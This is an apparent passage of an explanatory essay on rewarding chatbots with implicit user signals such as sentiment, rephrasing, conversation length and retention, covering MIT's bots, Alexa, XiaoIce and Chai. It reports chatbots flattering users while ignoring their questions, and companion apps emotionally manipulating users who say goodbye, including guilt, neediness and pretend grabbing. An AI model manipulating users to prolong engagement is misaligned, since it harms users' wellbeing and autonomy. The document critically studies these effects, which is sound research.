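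After training, the researchers noticed that the bots had become more polite, cheerful and supportive. When one user asked what was up, a bot answered, "hey, i hope you have a great day and i wish you the best." The user thanked it for being so sweet, which scores high on user sentiment even though the bot had ignored the question. Bots trained only on laughter became especially supportive and cheerful. People often laugh to be friendly, so kindness may have drawn a "haha" more easily than jokes.

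The bots also repeated themselves more than the starting model, and their largest losses were on diversity. Jaques and colleagues suspect that, with so few logs, the bots settled on a narrow range of conversations that had earned high rewards. The small amount of data may therefore be partly to blame, so the result doesn't show that user sentiment is a bad reward in general. The researchers also chose the weights and the stopping point for training by chatting with the bots, which makes the exact scores hard to interpret.

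### What the longer horizon added and what it cost

A reward summed over several turns can credit a reply for benefits that appear later. *Improving Multi-turn Emotional Support Dialogue Generation with Lookahead Strategy Planning* (2022) describes a support chatbot that estimates how its choices will affect the user in later turns. In one example, a user wrote that friends were mocking their face, and the bot asked whether they had tried talking to the friends about it. With the lookahead, the bot tended to explore the user's situation early in a conversation, before offering comfort, as counselling textbooks recommend.

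Jaques and colleagues trained every bot with the same discount of 0.5, so their experiments can't show whether counting later rewards helped. The natural comparison would have been a bot trained with a discount of 0, which counts only the immediate reward.

The closest work came from another group. In *HappyBot*, Shin, Xu and colleagues (2019) trained a model to predict the sentiment of the user's next message and used the prediction as the reward for each reply. The predictor was correct about 71% of the time. Crowdworkers rated replies to 50 conversations from 1 to 5 and gave this bot 3.33 for empathy, against 3.01 for the same bot without reinforcement learning and 3.18 for a bot rewarded for its own cheerful tone. When a user described freezing before a rollercoaster ride, the bot rewarded for its own tone said it sounded like a lot of fun, while the bot rewarded for the user's predicted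 sentiment guessed the user had been scared. The example is hand-picked, but it shows that training a bot to make users happier needn't make it falsely cheerful.

HappyBot beat its starting model and the MIT bots didn't, but the tests were very different. Shin and colleagues' raters read single replies to existing conversations, where a bot that says much the same thing every time can still look good. *Approximating Interactive Human Evaluation with Self-Play for Open-Domain Dialog Systems* (2019), an earlier paper from the MIT group, argues against this kind of test on similar grounds, saying that ratings of static conversations miss qualities that only appear when people talk to the bot.

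A longer horizon makes the reward noisier, because users' moods vary for reasons unrelated to the bot and each added message brings in more of that variation. If each message's score has independent random noise, the discounted sum has 1.33 times the variance of a single score at a discount of 0.5, and 5.3 times at 0.9. At 0.9, detecting the effect of a reply that changes only the next message would take about five times as much data. Q-learning avoids some of this noise by using an estimate in place of the later scores, but that estimate introduces the overrating problem.

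In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Open-Domain Dialog*, Saleh, Jaques and colleagues (2019) argue that it is also very hard to assign a reward earned over several turns to individual words from a vocabulary of 20,000. They also rewarded choices about the whole message, and generated training conversations by having the bot talk to a copy of itself. They stopped each conversation after seven messages because longer ones tended to drift off-topic and become incoherent.

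### What replaced the method

The MIT bots were recurrent networks with about 77 million parameters that took only the last five messages as input. Transformers, the architecture behind today's chatbots, have replaced such networks, and RLHF has largely replaced word-by-word Q-learning. Because a reward model scores complete replies, RLHF does not need to estimate the value of every possible next word. InstructGPT's training kept the penalty for moving away from a pretrained model. Extrapolation error also remains, now in the reward model, which can overrate replies unlike any it was trained on.

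Jiang and colleagues' method does a similar job more simply for rewards over several turns. Their reward model learns from the scores that followed each logged reply, so its predictions can't be inflated by taking a maximum over untried words. But those predictions describe how conversations went when the old chatbot wrote all the later replies.

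## Alexa: rephrasing and silence as signs of failure

The MIT bots made small talk, which rarely has a right answer. People who talk to Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, mostly want something specific, such as a song or a weather forecast, and when they don't get it they often ask again in other words. *Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI Agents* (Ponnusamy, Ghias and colleagues, 2019) describes how Amazon used these second attempts to correct Alexa's mistakes without paying annotators.

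In their main example, a customer asks for the band Imagine Dragons. Alexa's speech recognizer transcribes the request as "play maj and dragons", and Alexa replies that it can't find the artist. Some customers give up at this point, and some ask for pop music instead. Others repeat "play imagine dragons" more clearly, which gives developers both a label marking the first request as a failure and a corrected version of it. Developers would otherwise have to pay for both, and a thumbs-down would provide only the label.

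### Finding the wording that works

A single rephrasing is weak evidence, because the second attempt may fail too, or the customer may have moved on to something else. Ponnusamy and colleagues therefore pooled three months of logs from millions of customers:

1. They cut the logs into sessions, in which each request came at most 45 seconds after the one before.
2. They replaced each request with Alexa's interpretation of it. "Play despicable me" became an instruction to play music with the album name "despicable me", so that different wordings with the same interpretation counted together.
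3. They marked how each session ended. It failed if the customer finished with something like "stop", or left after Alexa had reported a problem. Every other session counted as a success.
4. They counted how often each request led to each other request, to success or to failure, and turned the counts into probabilities.

The result is an *absorbing Markov chain*, a model that moves between states with fixed probabilities until it reaches an end state that it can't leave. For a request s and a possible replacement t, the score is

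$$\Phi(t\mid s)=P(\text{success}\mid t)\,\sum_{n\ge 0}P^{(n)}(t\mid s)$$

Here P⁽ⁿ⁾(t | s) is the probability that a customer who starts with s is at t after n more requests, and P(success | t) is the probability that the session ends successfully right after t. Their product is the probability that a customer who starts with s ends up succeeding with t. The system picks the t with the highest score, and if that is s itself, it leaves the request unchanged.

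In one small example, customers in three sessions were trying to play the album *Despicable Me*. After the first wording, they repeated it once, ended the session in failure once, and tried two other wordings once each, so each outcome has a probability of 1/4. Both alternatives led to "play despicable me", which worked. If x is the chance of reaching that request from the first wording, then x = x/4 + 1/2, which makes x two-thirds. The first wording never succeeded on its own, so the system replaces it, and customers who would have given up benefit from the rephrasing of those who kept trying.

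### What Amazon changed and how it tested it

The rewriting system sits between the speech recognizer and the software that interprets requests. It looks up the transcribed text in a table, which Amazon updates daily, and passes on the replacement if there is one. Amazon used the feedback to change requests so that the existing software would handle them better, not to train whatever produces Alexa's replies. The system therefore relied on the same evidence as a next-message reward, but it was not one and could not learn to flatter or provoke customers.

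Annotators checked 5,679 rewrites and found 93.4% of them accurate. For each rewrite that made the customer's experience worse, 12 improved it. A neural network trained on pairs of failed requests and successful rephrasings got 55.2% right on the same requests. Ponnusamy and colleagues think the chain did better partly because it used all the logs and took into account how often each rephrasing occurred.

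They then ran a two-week A/B test on live traffic, comparing rewritten requests with requests left alone. Rewriting reduced the rate of defective interactions by more than 30%. Three months after the launch, 11.8 rewrites were doing significantly better than the original wording for every one doing significantly worse.

The 30% figure seems to apply only to requests that the system rewrote, not to all of Alexa's mistakes. A model decided what counted as a defect by reading the customer's words and Alexa's response, so the test used much the same kind of evidence that the system had learned from. The annotators' judgments are more independent, and they also favour the system.

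The bad rewrites show a weakness in counting silence as success. For example, the system changed "play carter five by lil wayne" to "play carter four by lil wayne". Ponnusamy and colleagues suggest that requests like the original may have been failing for part of the period, so customers asked for something similar instead. When a customer accepts a substitute and stops complaining, the logs look the same as when a customer gets what they wanted.

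### When the logs contain the system's own rewrites

Once the rewrites were live, they changed the logs that the next version learned from. *Self-Aware Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI* (Ponnusamy, Mathialagan and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of Lorde's song "Team". Alexa often misheard requests for it as "play theme", and the system learned to replace this with "play team by lorde". Customers then got their song and stopped rephrasing. But the logs recorded the success under "play theme", so the system treated that request as correct and dropped the rewrite. The complaints then returned, and the cycle repeated.

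Always crediting the rewrite causes the opposite problem. If the system wrongly changes "play la da dee" to "play lady", the customer's original request starts to look defective. To solve this, the researchers compared how well each request did with and without its rewrite, and gave the rewrite less weight if customers followed it with a similar-sounding request. In an A/B test lasting nearly six weeks, the new system had 23% to 31% fewer defects than the old one, depending on the language.

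Daily retraining gave Amazon fresh data from its current system, but the old version attributed customers' reactions to the wrong cause. The new version can still be slow to detect some failures. If a popular rewrite suddenly stops working, many customers may get bad results before the new evidence outweighs the old.

### Predicting complaints in a social chatbot

Chirpy Cardinal, a chatbot built at Stanford, talked to Alexa customers for fun. It competed in the Alexa Prize, for which Amazon connected customers who said "let's chat" to a randomly chosen chatbot. See and Manning (2021), in *Understanding and predicting user dissatisfaction in a neural generative chatbot*, studied 393,841 replies that a small language model had written for it, along with what users said next. They counted eight kinds of message as dissatisfied:

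| Kind of message | Example | Share of messages (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Wants to end the conversation | "end the conversation please" | 3.68 |
| Doesn't understand the bot | "what do you mean" | 2.28 |
| Offensive | "will you talk dirty" | 1.54 |
| Wants another topic | "change the subject" | 0.59 |
| Criticizes the bot | "you're bad at this" | 0.56 |
| Says the bot misheard or ignored them | "that's not what i said" | 0.24 |
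| Objects on privacy grounds | "none of your business" | 0.11 |
| Says the bot repeated itself | "you already said that" | 0.03 |

The shares are estimates from classifiers that combined hand-written patterns with 3,240 messages labelled by a team member. A separate classifier estimated that 11.56% of messages showed some dissatisfaction, which is more than the sum of the rows.

See and Manning considered using sentiment but decided against it. People sometimes have unhappy things to say, which is also a problem with rewarding joy. Sentiment classifiers tend not to distinguish feelings about the conversation from other feelings.

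But users let most mistakes pass. An annotator found errors in 53 of 100 randomly chosen replies, and users complained immediately about only eight of those 53. Some users explained things to the bot instead, such as that cleaning your room means "you pick things up and put them away". Others complained when the bot had done nothing obviously wrong. For example, when it asked what they were up to that day, some asked if it was spying on them.

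See and Manning then trained a model to predict dissatisfaction from the conversation and the bot's reply, before the user had answered. Its predictions correlated at 0.30 with the classifier's labels and 0.28 with human labels, so noisy labels were probably not the main reason for the low correlation. A version given only the earlier conversation reached 0.25, and one given only the reply reached 0.23. The full model's predictions were related to whether the user was already annoyed (0.26), but hardly at all to whether the reply contained an error (0.02).

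Even so, the model was useful for reranking. See and Manning took 270 conversations in which the user had been clear and was not already dissatisfied, and generated 20 candidate replies for each. In a blind comparison, an evaluator preferred the reply with the lowest predicted dissatisfaction in 46.3% of cases and a randomly chosen alternative in 35.6%, with no preference in the rest (p = 0.03). See and Manning suggest that reranking worked because all the candidates answered the same conversation. The user's mood was therefore the same for all 20, and only differences between the replies could affect the ranking.

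This evidence is modest. One evaluator compared the reranked replies with randomly chosen candidates, whereas the live bot normally chose the longest candidate that contained a question. See and Manning didn't test the reranked replies on users. The model had also partly learned which questions annoy people. "What happened?" drew more dissatisfaction than "Did you have fun?", so reranking might favour cheerful questions even when something sad had happened.

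Dissatisfaction is hard to detect even after the user has responded. Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fluent Responses*, used 824 messages to ChatGPT from users who had marked which replies disappointed them. Their best classifiers reached an average precision of about 33%, compared with 17.8% for random guessing. GPT-5.1 reached about 26% when it saw only the user's message. The dataset is small, but the results suggest that many disappointed users don't say so in a recognizable way.

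### What it means when the user leaves

The most common kind of dissatisfaction in See and Manning's table was wanting to stop. They acknowledge that every user has to stop eventually, but they count it as dissatisfaction because it often follows a poor reply. Amazon's rewriting system, by contrast, treated leaving as success unless something had visibly gone wrong. Pang and colleagues' "replied" label was 0 whenever the user left. *TRACE* (2026), which describes a system for finding failures in AI agents, puts ending a session abruptly in the same high-confidence category as a thumbs-down.

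Search engine researchers faced this problem earlier. They had generally taken it as a bad sign when someone searched, clicked on nothing and didn't search again. Li, Huffman and Tokuda (2009), in *Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search*, pointed out that the results page itself might have answered the question, and called this *good abandonment*. They sampled abandoned Google searches from the United States, Japan and China and judged which ones an ideal results page could have answered, such as "1 USD in GBP" but not "free ringtones". The share of abandoned searches that qualified ranged from 19% on computers in Japan to 55% on phones in the United States.

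These figures are upper bounds, because Li and colleagues had to guess what people wanted. They give the example of a search that one of them made while watching a basketball game. He looked up "iupui", the name of one of the teams, saw on the results page which university it was, and put his phone away. They would have classified that search as one that a results page couldn't satisfy.

People also leave for reasons unrelated to the answer. *Leaving So Soon?* (2012) asked searchers why they had stopped and found that in one in five cases the reason had nothing to do with satisfaction.

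Chatbots answer questions directly, so good abandonment should be common with them, but the logs rarely show it. In *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations* (2026), 49 of 67 conversations about buying something had no relevant later message from the user, and none of the 67 showed whether the user bought anything. Developers sometimes have other evidence. For music, *Large-scale Hybrid Approach for Predicting User Satisfaction with Conversational Agents* (2020) describes 30 seconds of playback as a common sign of satisfaction, but text answers have no equivalent.

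The score that developers give to leaving can decide which reply they reward. Suppose people ask a chatbot when their local pharmacy closes on Sundays, and 100 people get each of two replies:

- **"At 5 p.m."** This is correct. Ninety people leave with the answer and ten say thanks.
- **"Hours vary by branch. Shall I look yours up?"** Thirty people say "yes, please", thirty repeat the question in irritation, and forty give up and leave.

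If "thanks" and "yes, please" score 1 and a repeated question scores 0, the average scores are:

| Score for leaving | "At 5 p.m." | "Hours vary by branch…" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| 1 with the answer, 0 without it | 1.00 | 0.30 |

Scoring every departure as 0 gives the worse reply the higher score. With these numbers, the correct answer scores higher only if a departure counts for more than 0.4. The last row gives the right scores, but developers can't compute it from the log, where the ninety people who got their answer look the same as the forty who gave up.

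Scoring every departure as 1 can also reward the wrong reply. Suppose the ten people who wrote back after "At 5 p.m." had asked "And on Saturdays?", and a classifier had mistaken this for a repeat of the question. The correct answer would then score 0.90. If the chatbot had said only "Hours vary by branch" and all 100 people had given up, that reply would score 1.00. Training on the label would then make the chatbot more likely to give answers that discourage people from asking again.

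## XiaoIce, Chai and companion apps: rewarding longer conversations

Developers of social chatbots tend to assume that a long conversation is a good sign, because their users come to talk. With an assistant like Alexa, a long exchange about playing a song usually means that something has gone wrong. Microsoft judged its chatbot XiaoIce by the length of its conversations. Chai Research, whose app lets people chat with invented characters, went further and trained reward models to make conversations longer.

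### XiaoIce and turns per session

Microsoft launched XiaoIce ("Little Ice") in China in May 2014 with the persona of an 18-year-old girl. By July 2018 it operated in five countries and 660 million users had subscribed. In *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2018) propose judging social chatbots by *conversation-turns per session* (CPS), the average number of turns in one sitting.

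XiaoIce's conversation turns per session (CPS) rose from 5 for the first version to 23 for the fourth, in 2016, and stayed there for the next two versions. Zhou and colleagues compare this with 1 to 3 for digital assistants, 14.6 for chatbots in the Alexa Prize, and 9 for conversations between people in their own user study. The last comparison doesn't show that XiaoIce was better company than a friend.

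A chatbot can inflate CPS with replies such as "I don't understand, what do you mean?", which often get an answer, but people soon tire of a chatbot that keeps using them. Zhou and colleagues therefore average CPS over one to six months of conversations with millions of active users, and they describe the result as a measure of long-term engagement.

Averaging over months doesn't fully solve the problem, because people who get bored and leave also drop out of the average. Suppose 80 casual users each have one session of 5 turns and 20 enthusiasts each have one session of 30 turns. The average is 10 turns. If all the casual users leave, it rises to 30. Only a count of users would reveal the loss, and Microsoft tracked that too. *Neural Approaches to Conversational Information Retrieval* (2022) notes that designers of information systems treat turns per session as a short-term signal and sessions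 per user as the long-term one.

In Microsoft's own tests, conversation turns per session (CPS) didn't change significantly when the team added software to recognize users' feelings, but the number of active users rose from 0.5 million to 5.1 million in three months. A rise that large probably had other causes as well.

### A decision process used as a design guide

Zhou and colleagues describe chatting as a *Markov decision process*, the standard setting for reinforcement learning. At every turn, the chatbot observes the state of the conversation, chooses an action and receives a reward from the user's response. A top-level policy picks a skill, such as general chat, comforting or ticket booking, and the skill's own policy picks the reply. The goal is to maximize expected CPS, which amounts to multi-turn optimization with a score of 1 for every message from the user and no discount:

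$$J_{\text{CPS}}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 1}\mathbf{1}[\text{the user answers reply } t]\Big]$$

But Microsoft did not train XiaoIce as a whole on this objective. Engineers built the parts separately, and mostly used CPS to test them:

| Part | What it learned from | Effect on CPS in live tests |
|---|---|---|
| Reply generators | Online conversations, XiaoIce's own logs, and sentences from lectures and news | +0.5 from adding a neural generator and the lecture and news sentences |
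| Reply ranker | 50,000 dialogues that people had rated by hand | Not reported separately |
| Topic manager | 50,000 sessions in which people had labelled the topics | +0.5 over a month |
| Image comments | 28 million images with six comments each, rated automatically from users' behaviour | Doubled in conversations with images |
| Most of the 230 skills | Hand-written rules and templates | Judged by active users and how often people triggered them |

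Annotators rating replies for XiaoIce's ranker gave a 2 to an empathetic reply that was likely to drive the conversation and a 0 to one that was likely to end it. The ranker therefore learned from their predictions of user engagement. In one published example, a user has a stomach ache. "Exercise is good for your health" got a 0, a question about drinking hot water got a 1, and an invitation to come and talk to XiaoIce as a distraction got a 2.

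XiaoIce's image comments came closest to a next-message reward. Microsoft rated each comment based on how often users had followed up on it and used randomly chosen comments as bad examples, so the ranker learned to prefer comments that got a response. For a photo of someone pretending to prop up the Leaning Tower of Pisa, offering to help hold it ranks above naming the tower.

Zhou and colleagues say that the decision process provided "useful design guidelines", and they leave joint training of all the parts with reinforcement learning to future work. XiaoIce is therefore mainly an example of engagement used as a metric. A team that keeps whatever lengthens conversations also optimizes for length, but slowly and with people making each decision.

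### Chai's labels

Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, used engagement to choose their chatbot's replies. They built the chatbot by fine-tuning GPT-J, an open language model with 6 billion parameters, on novels because ordinary chat data had made it bland.

Their main label counts a reply as engaging if the user sends at least K more messages after it. In a conversation with N replies, reply i scores 1 if N − i is at least K, and otherwise 0. If a user leaves after the sixth reply, the labels are:

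| | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 | Reply 4 | Reply 5 | Reply 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| K = 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| K = 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With K = 1, this is the same next-message reward as the "replied" label that Pang and colleagues tried on BlenderBot. With K = 2, a reply scores 1 only if the user answers both that reply and the next one. This is a mild form of multi-turn optimization, although the label is a yes-or-no threshold and not a sum of scores.

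Training on a label that depends only on the next message can make whole conversations much longer. If a user answers each reply with probability q, regardless of what came before, the expected number of user messages, including the first, is 1/(1 − q). At q = 0.95 that is 20 messages, and at q = 0.967 it is about 30. Raising q by less than two percentage points therefore makes the average conversation about 50% longer. Including later messages in the label helps only if some replies make an answer more likely now but less likely later, as "what do you mean?" does.

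Irvine and colleagues also tried a label based on retries. Chai's users can press a button to replace a reply with a new one, and the *retry rate* is the share of replies that users regenerate at least once. The label is 0 for replies that were regenerated and 1 for the rest. This is implicit feedback, because people press the button to get a better reply, not to rate the old one. A retry is less ambiguous than a user leaving, because someone who asks for a replacement is usually unhappy with the reply, although a few may just be curious about the alternatives.

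The third source of labels was explicit feedback. The app prompted users to rate 5% of replies from one to four stars, and 84% of the ratings were four stars.

### The reward model and best-of-4 selection

For each label, the team trained a reward model to predict the probability that a reply would score 1, given the conversation so far. The models were versions of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, and had 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. They performed best when given the last 256 tokens (word fragments) of the conversation.

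The training data came from 50 million partial conversations, each ending with a chatbot reply. Every full conversation appears once for each of its replies, so a 200-turn conversation contributes 200 examples and a 5-turn conversation contributes 5. Unless the team corrected for this, the reward model mostly learned what keeps the longest conversations going, and those may not be typical of how most people use the app.

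Irvine and colleagues then used sample-and-rerank, generating four replies to each message with GPT-J and sending the best one. They described this as a first step towards reinforcement learning, and hoped eventually to alternate between retraining the chatbot and the reward model on the latest conversations.

As with BlenderBot, reranking could only select from replies the chatbot was already likely to write. If the chatbot writes a certain kind of reply 5% of the time, reranking four candidates with a reward model that always ranks that kind first can raise its share to at most 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%.

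### What happened to conversation length and retention

The team usually compared each reward model with no reward model for at least 12 hours on new and existing users. They measured mean conversation length, the average number of user messages per session. If a model beat the previous best, they ran a longer test on new users, with at least 10,000 in each group, and recorded who was still using the app over the next 30 days.

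More training data helped most. In the short tests, the gain in conversation length grew by about 11 percentage points for every tenfold increase in training examples, and reached about 50% with 24 million. A tenfold increase in the size of the reward model added only about 5 points. Using eight candidates instead of four lengthened conversations by another 7%, but the team stayed with four to save money and time. An artificial one-second delay shortened conversations by 3%.

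Labelling the last two replies in a conversation as bad (K = 2) worked better than labelling only the last one (K = 1), and raising K to 4 or 8 didn't help further. The size of the improvement is unknown because the published text has "X%" where the number should be. Irvine and colleagues chose K = 2 because the reply before the last one may also have put the user off. It also gives the reward model two bad examples to learn from per conversation instead of one.

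The most interesting test ran for 30 days and compared three labels. The changes are relative to a group of users whose chatbot had no reward model:

| Label: the reply scores 1 if... | Conversation length | Retry rate | Retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the conversation continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| the user doesn't retry | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

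The label that lengthened conversations most improved retention the least. Each retention figure has a margin of error of about 4.5 points, so the retention gap between the continuation and retry labels is about twice its own margin of error and probably real. The gap between the retry label and the combined one could be due to chance.

It isn't clear why the retry label did so well. All three reward models reduced retries by about the same amount, so a lower retry rate can't explain the differences in retention. The continuation label may favour replies that leave something unresolved, such as a question or a cliffhanger, which people answer without enjoying the app more. Irvine and colleagues didn't analyse the replies that each reward model selected, so nobody can check this from the published results.

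The paper's abstract says that the method lengthened conversations by up to 70%, "which translates to a more than 30% increase in user retention". That wording suggests that longer conversations brought people back, but the retention figure comes from the combined label, which lengthened conversations by 16.8% in the same test. The 70% is higher than the results given in the text, where the best reward model for the team's own chatbot lengthened conversations by 51%. Switching to a different fine-tuned version of GPT-J and adding a reward model lengthened them by 54%, of which about 16 points came from the switch.

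Both percentages are relative. If 10 in 100 new users would normally be active after a month, a 30% increase means 13 in 100.

The star ratings were less useful as labels. Predicting whether a reply would get at least two or at least three stars lengthened conversations by about 9%, but predicting four stars had no clear effect (+1.2%, ±2.5 points). Avoiding bad replies seems to matter more than finding excellent ones. Earlier results from Hancock and colleagues' self-feeding chatbot also suggested this, because its users' complaints were much easier to recognize than their delight.

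Irvine and colleagues did not measure wellbeing, loneliness, dependence or harm. They also did not report whether users enjoyed the longer conversations, or whether the gain came from most users or a few heavy ones.

### What companion apps say when users leave

Chai is one of several *companion apps*, which offer friendship, romance or emotional support from a chatbot. The companies behind them earn money from subscriptions, in-app purchases or advertising, so they have a reason to keep people talking. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines the moment when users say goodbye, where this incentive conflicts most clearly with what they want.

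The researchers had OpenAI's language model GPT-4o play the user on six popular apps. After four exchanges, it sent a message such as "I think I'll log off now". They collected 200 of the replies to these messages from each app, and two of the authors judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative, with very high agreement. No real users were involved, although the abstract refers to "real farewells".

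The manipulative share was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. The five apps averaged 37.4%. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, had none. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon.

De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether the tactics work. They had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion built on GPT-4, and then choose and send a goodbye. Jessie answered with one of six randomly assigned messages, and people could leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange from a fictional app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it.

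| Jessie's answer to the goodbye | Extra time (seconds) | Extra messages | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary goodbye | 16 | 0.23 | 46 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 | 3.60 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm and says they aren't going | 63 | 1.59 | 74 |
| Complains that the user hasn't answered | 55 | 1.46 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 0.98 | 48 |
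| "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 42 | 0.93 | 70 |

All five manipulative answers kept people chatting longer than the ordinary goodbye. Based on how people said they had felt, curiosity explained the effect of "one more thing", anger explained some of the extra messages after the others, and enjoyment explained none of the increase. In a repeat of the experiment with 1,160 people, those who saw the "one more thing" message were more curious than the control group but expected no more enjoyment from continuing. The message worked as well after 5 minutes of chat as after 15.

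The researchers read 250 of the conversations in which people had replied to a manipulative answer. In three-quarters of them, people repeated that they wanted to leave. One asked, "Are you threatening me?" Chai's K = 1 label would count the chatbot's reply as a success because that user wrote back, and a polite goodbye that the user didn't answer as a failure.

Pang and colleagues suspected that BlenderBot's "replied" label rewarded provocation, but they couldn't test this on users. By randomly assigning participants, De Freitas and colleagues showed that a needy or threatening reply can draw more messages than a kind one, at least at the end of a conversation. The setting was artificial, since participants were paid and were told to say goodbye. Some may have stayed because they thought the study required it, but that would apply equally to the control group.

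### What the goodbyes reveal about training

De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the apps learned these tactics from rewards for long conversations. They name optimization of the model, developers' prompts and side effects of fine-tuning as possible causes.

Chai, the app in the sample whose developers had published an account of selecting replies for continued conversation, had the lowest share of manipulative goodbyes among the five commercial apps. This is only weak evidence against the idea that such selection leads to manipulative goodbyes, because Chai may have changed its methods between 2023 and 2025 and the apps differ in many other ways.

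Fiction is another plausible source of manipulative goodbyes. Character.ai and PolyBuzz offer millions of characters, many of them written by users, and jealous or clingy lovers are stock figures in romance. A model fine-tuned on novels, as Chai's was, can write a character who grabs the user's arm even if the model was never rewarded for it. A reward for continued conversation could then make such replies more common. With best-of-4 selection, a chatbot that wrote manipulative goodbyes 3.5% of the time could reach about 13%. That is close to Chai's figure, but the match doesn't show what caused it.

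Developers could settle the question by comparing goodbyes from the same chatbot with and without the reward model. Chai's experiments had these two groups, but Irvine and colleagues didn't look at goodbyes.

### Loneliness and time spent

Companion apps may also help people. De Freitas and colleagues cite their own earlier work as evidence that talking to an AI companion can reduce loneliness, largely because people feel heard. In one study from that work, participants talked to a GPT-4-based companion for 15 minutes a day for a week, and the data included 2,198 conversations with 314 people.

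We can learn little about heavy use from that design, because the researchers fixed the length of the conversations. A companion could reduce loneliness at 15 minutes a day and increase it at four hours, if the extra time replaced time with friends. Comparing heavy and light users of an app can't show whether heavy use increases loneliness, since lonely people may use the app more. A better test would randomly assign people to chatbots that differ in how strongly they encourage long conversations, then measure loneliness over months. De Freitas and colleagues also call for long-term studies in natural settings, especially of teenagers and of people who rely on companions for emotional support.

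### The FTC inquiry and California's law

In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies to answer questions about their companion chatbots, including how they test them for harm to children and teenagers and how they "monetize user engagement". The companies were Alphabet, Character Technologies (which runs Character.ai), Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. Chai Research and the companies behind Replika, Talkie and PolyBuzz were not among them.

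The FTC issued the orders under a power that lets it conduct broad studies without a specific law enforcement purpose, so they did not accuse anyone of breaking the law. The inquiry's progress as of October 2026 is unclear. It is separate from the investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies that the FTC confirmed on September 30, 2026. Keith (2026), in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*, links that investigation to concerns about increasingly autonomous systems.

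California has gone further with SB 243, its first companion-chatbot law, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025 and which took effect on January 1, 2026. According to Mondaq's *AI Chatbots Face Rising Legal And Legislative Scrutiny*, companies must tell users that they are talking to an AI if they might think otherwise, and must remind users under 18 every three hours to take a break. Hours after signing the law, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept chatbots from minors unless companies could ensure that they couldn't engage in sexual conversations or encourage self-harm, according to Education Week's *New California Laws Aim to Protect Kids From Social Media* (2026).

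On September 10, 2026, Newsom signed SB 1119, which replaces SB 243's rules for minors. Lawmakers named it Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI, which nevertheless supported the bill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026).

Under the California law summarized in National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*, companies must establish users' ages or give everyone the protections meant for children. By default, a child can use a companion chatbot for at most one hour at a stretch and two hours a day, without push notifications. The chatbot can't keep a lasting memory of earlier conversations, with some exceptions from the age of 16. Only a parent can change these settings. Companies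 must assess risks to children before they release a new chatbot. Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws* describes the law as the first in the country to require independent child safety audits.

A time limit caps how long a child can talk, whatever reward the developer used in training. It is crude, but regulators can check it from outside, whereas checking whether a company trains on conversation length requires access to its training process. Microsoft had imposed a tighter limit on XiaoIce years earlier, ending every session after 30 minutes "for the sake of the user's health" to make people take breaks.

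### Whether engagement shows value

*From Eliza to XiaoIce* (2018), an earlier paper on Microsoft's chatbot, treats long sessions as proof that XiaoIce is valuable in people's daily lives. Irvine and colleagues argue similarly that people who find a chatbot captivating talk to it longer and come back more often.

This argument has some force. Adults can decide for themselves whether to spend an evening on a companion app. Publishers and broadcasters also treat it as a good sign when people finish a novel or keep watching a series. The alternatives have problems too, since users rate few replies and most of Chai's ratings were the maximum. A social chatbot usually has no task to complete, so a long conversation isn't a sign of failure the way it would be with Alexa.

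De Freitas and colleagues' reply is that people can stay longer without getting anything they value. Their participants sent more messages out of curiosity, irritation or politeness, often while trying to leave. A defender of engagement could answer that retention is the better measure, because people don't come back to an app that annoys them, and Chai's 30-day test does suggest that retention picks up something that conversation length misses. (Meta's developers later chose heart reactions as a training signal partly because they were correlated with retention.)

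But the tactic that kept people longest in the experiments was "one more thing", and people who read that message were no more inclined to quit the app than those who read a neutral one. If real users react the same way, rewarding retention wouldn't discourage the tactic. This is only a suspicion, because what people say they would do with a fictional app is a rough guide to what they do over months.

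Retention also rises when people come back because they have become dependent. Zhou and colleagues worried that XiaoIce, their own chatbot, had such a "perfect" personality that users might come to expect the impossible from real people and become addicted. They also asked whether a user should stay in control when she is isolating herself by talking only to XiaoIce. They wanted the chatbot to help people connect with each other, and had it suggest going to bed to anyone who tried to start a long conversation at 2 a.m. These problems would show up in CPS only as a higher score.

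Averages can also hide what happens to a few people. XiaoIce's longest recorded conversation had 7,151 turns and lasted 29 hours and 33 minutes. It adds as many turns to the total as 311 average sessions, but it probably wasn't 311 times as good for the user. Rare harms, meanwhile, barely affect the total. De Freitas and colleagues mention Chai in connection with a 2023 news report about a man who took his own life after a chatbot had allegedly encouraged him. Even if a reward model doubled the risk of something so rare, a test on groups of 10,000 people would almost certainly miss the increase.

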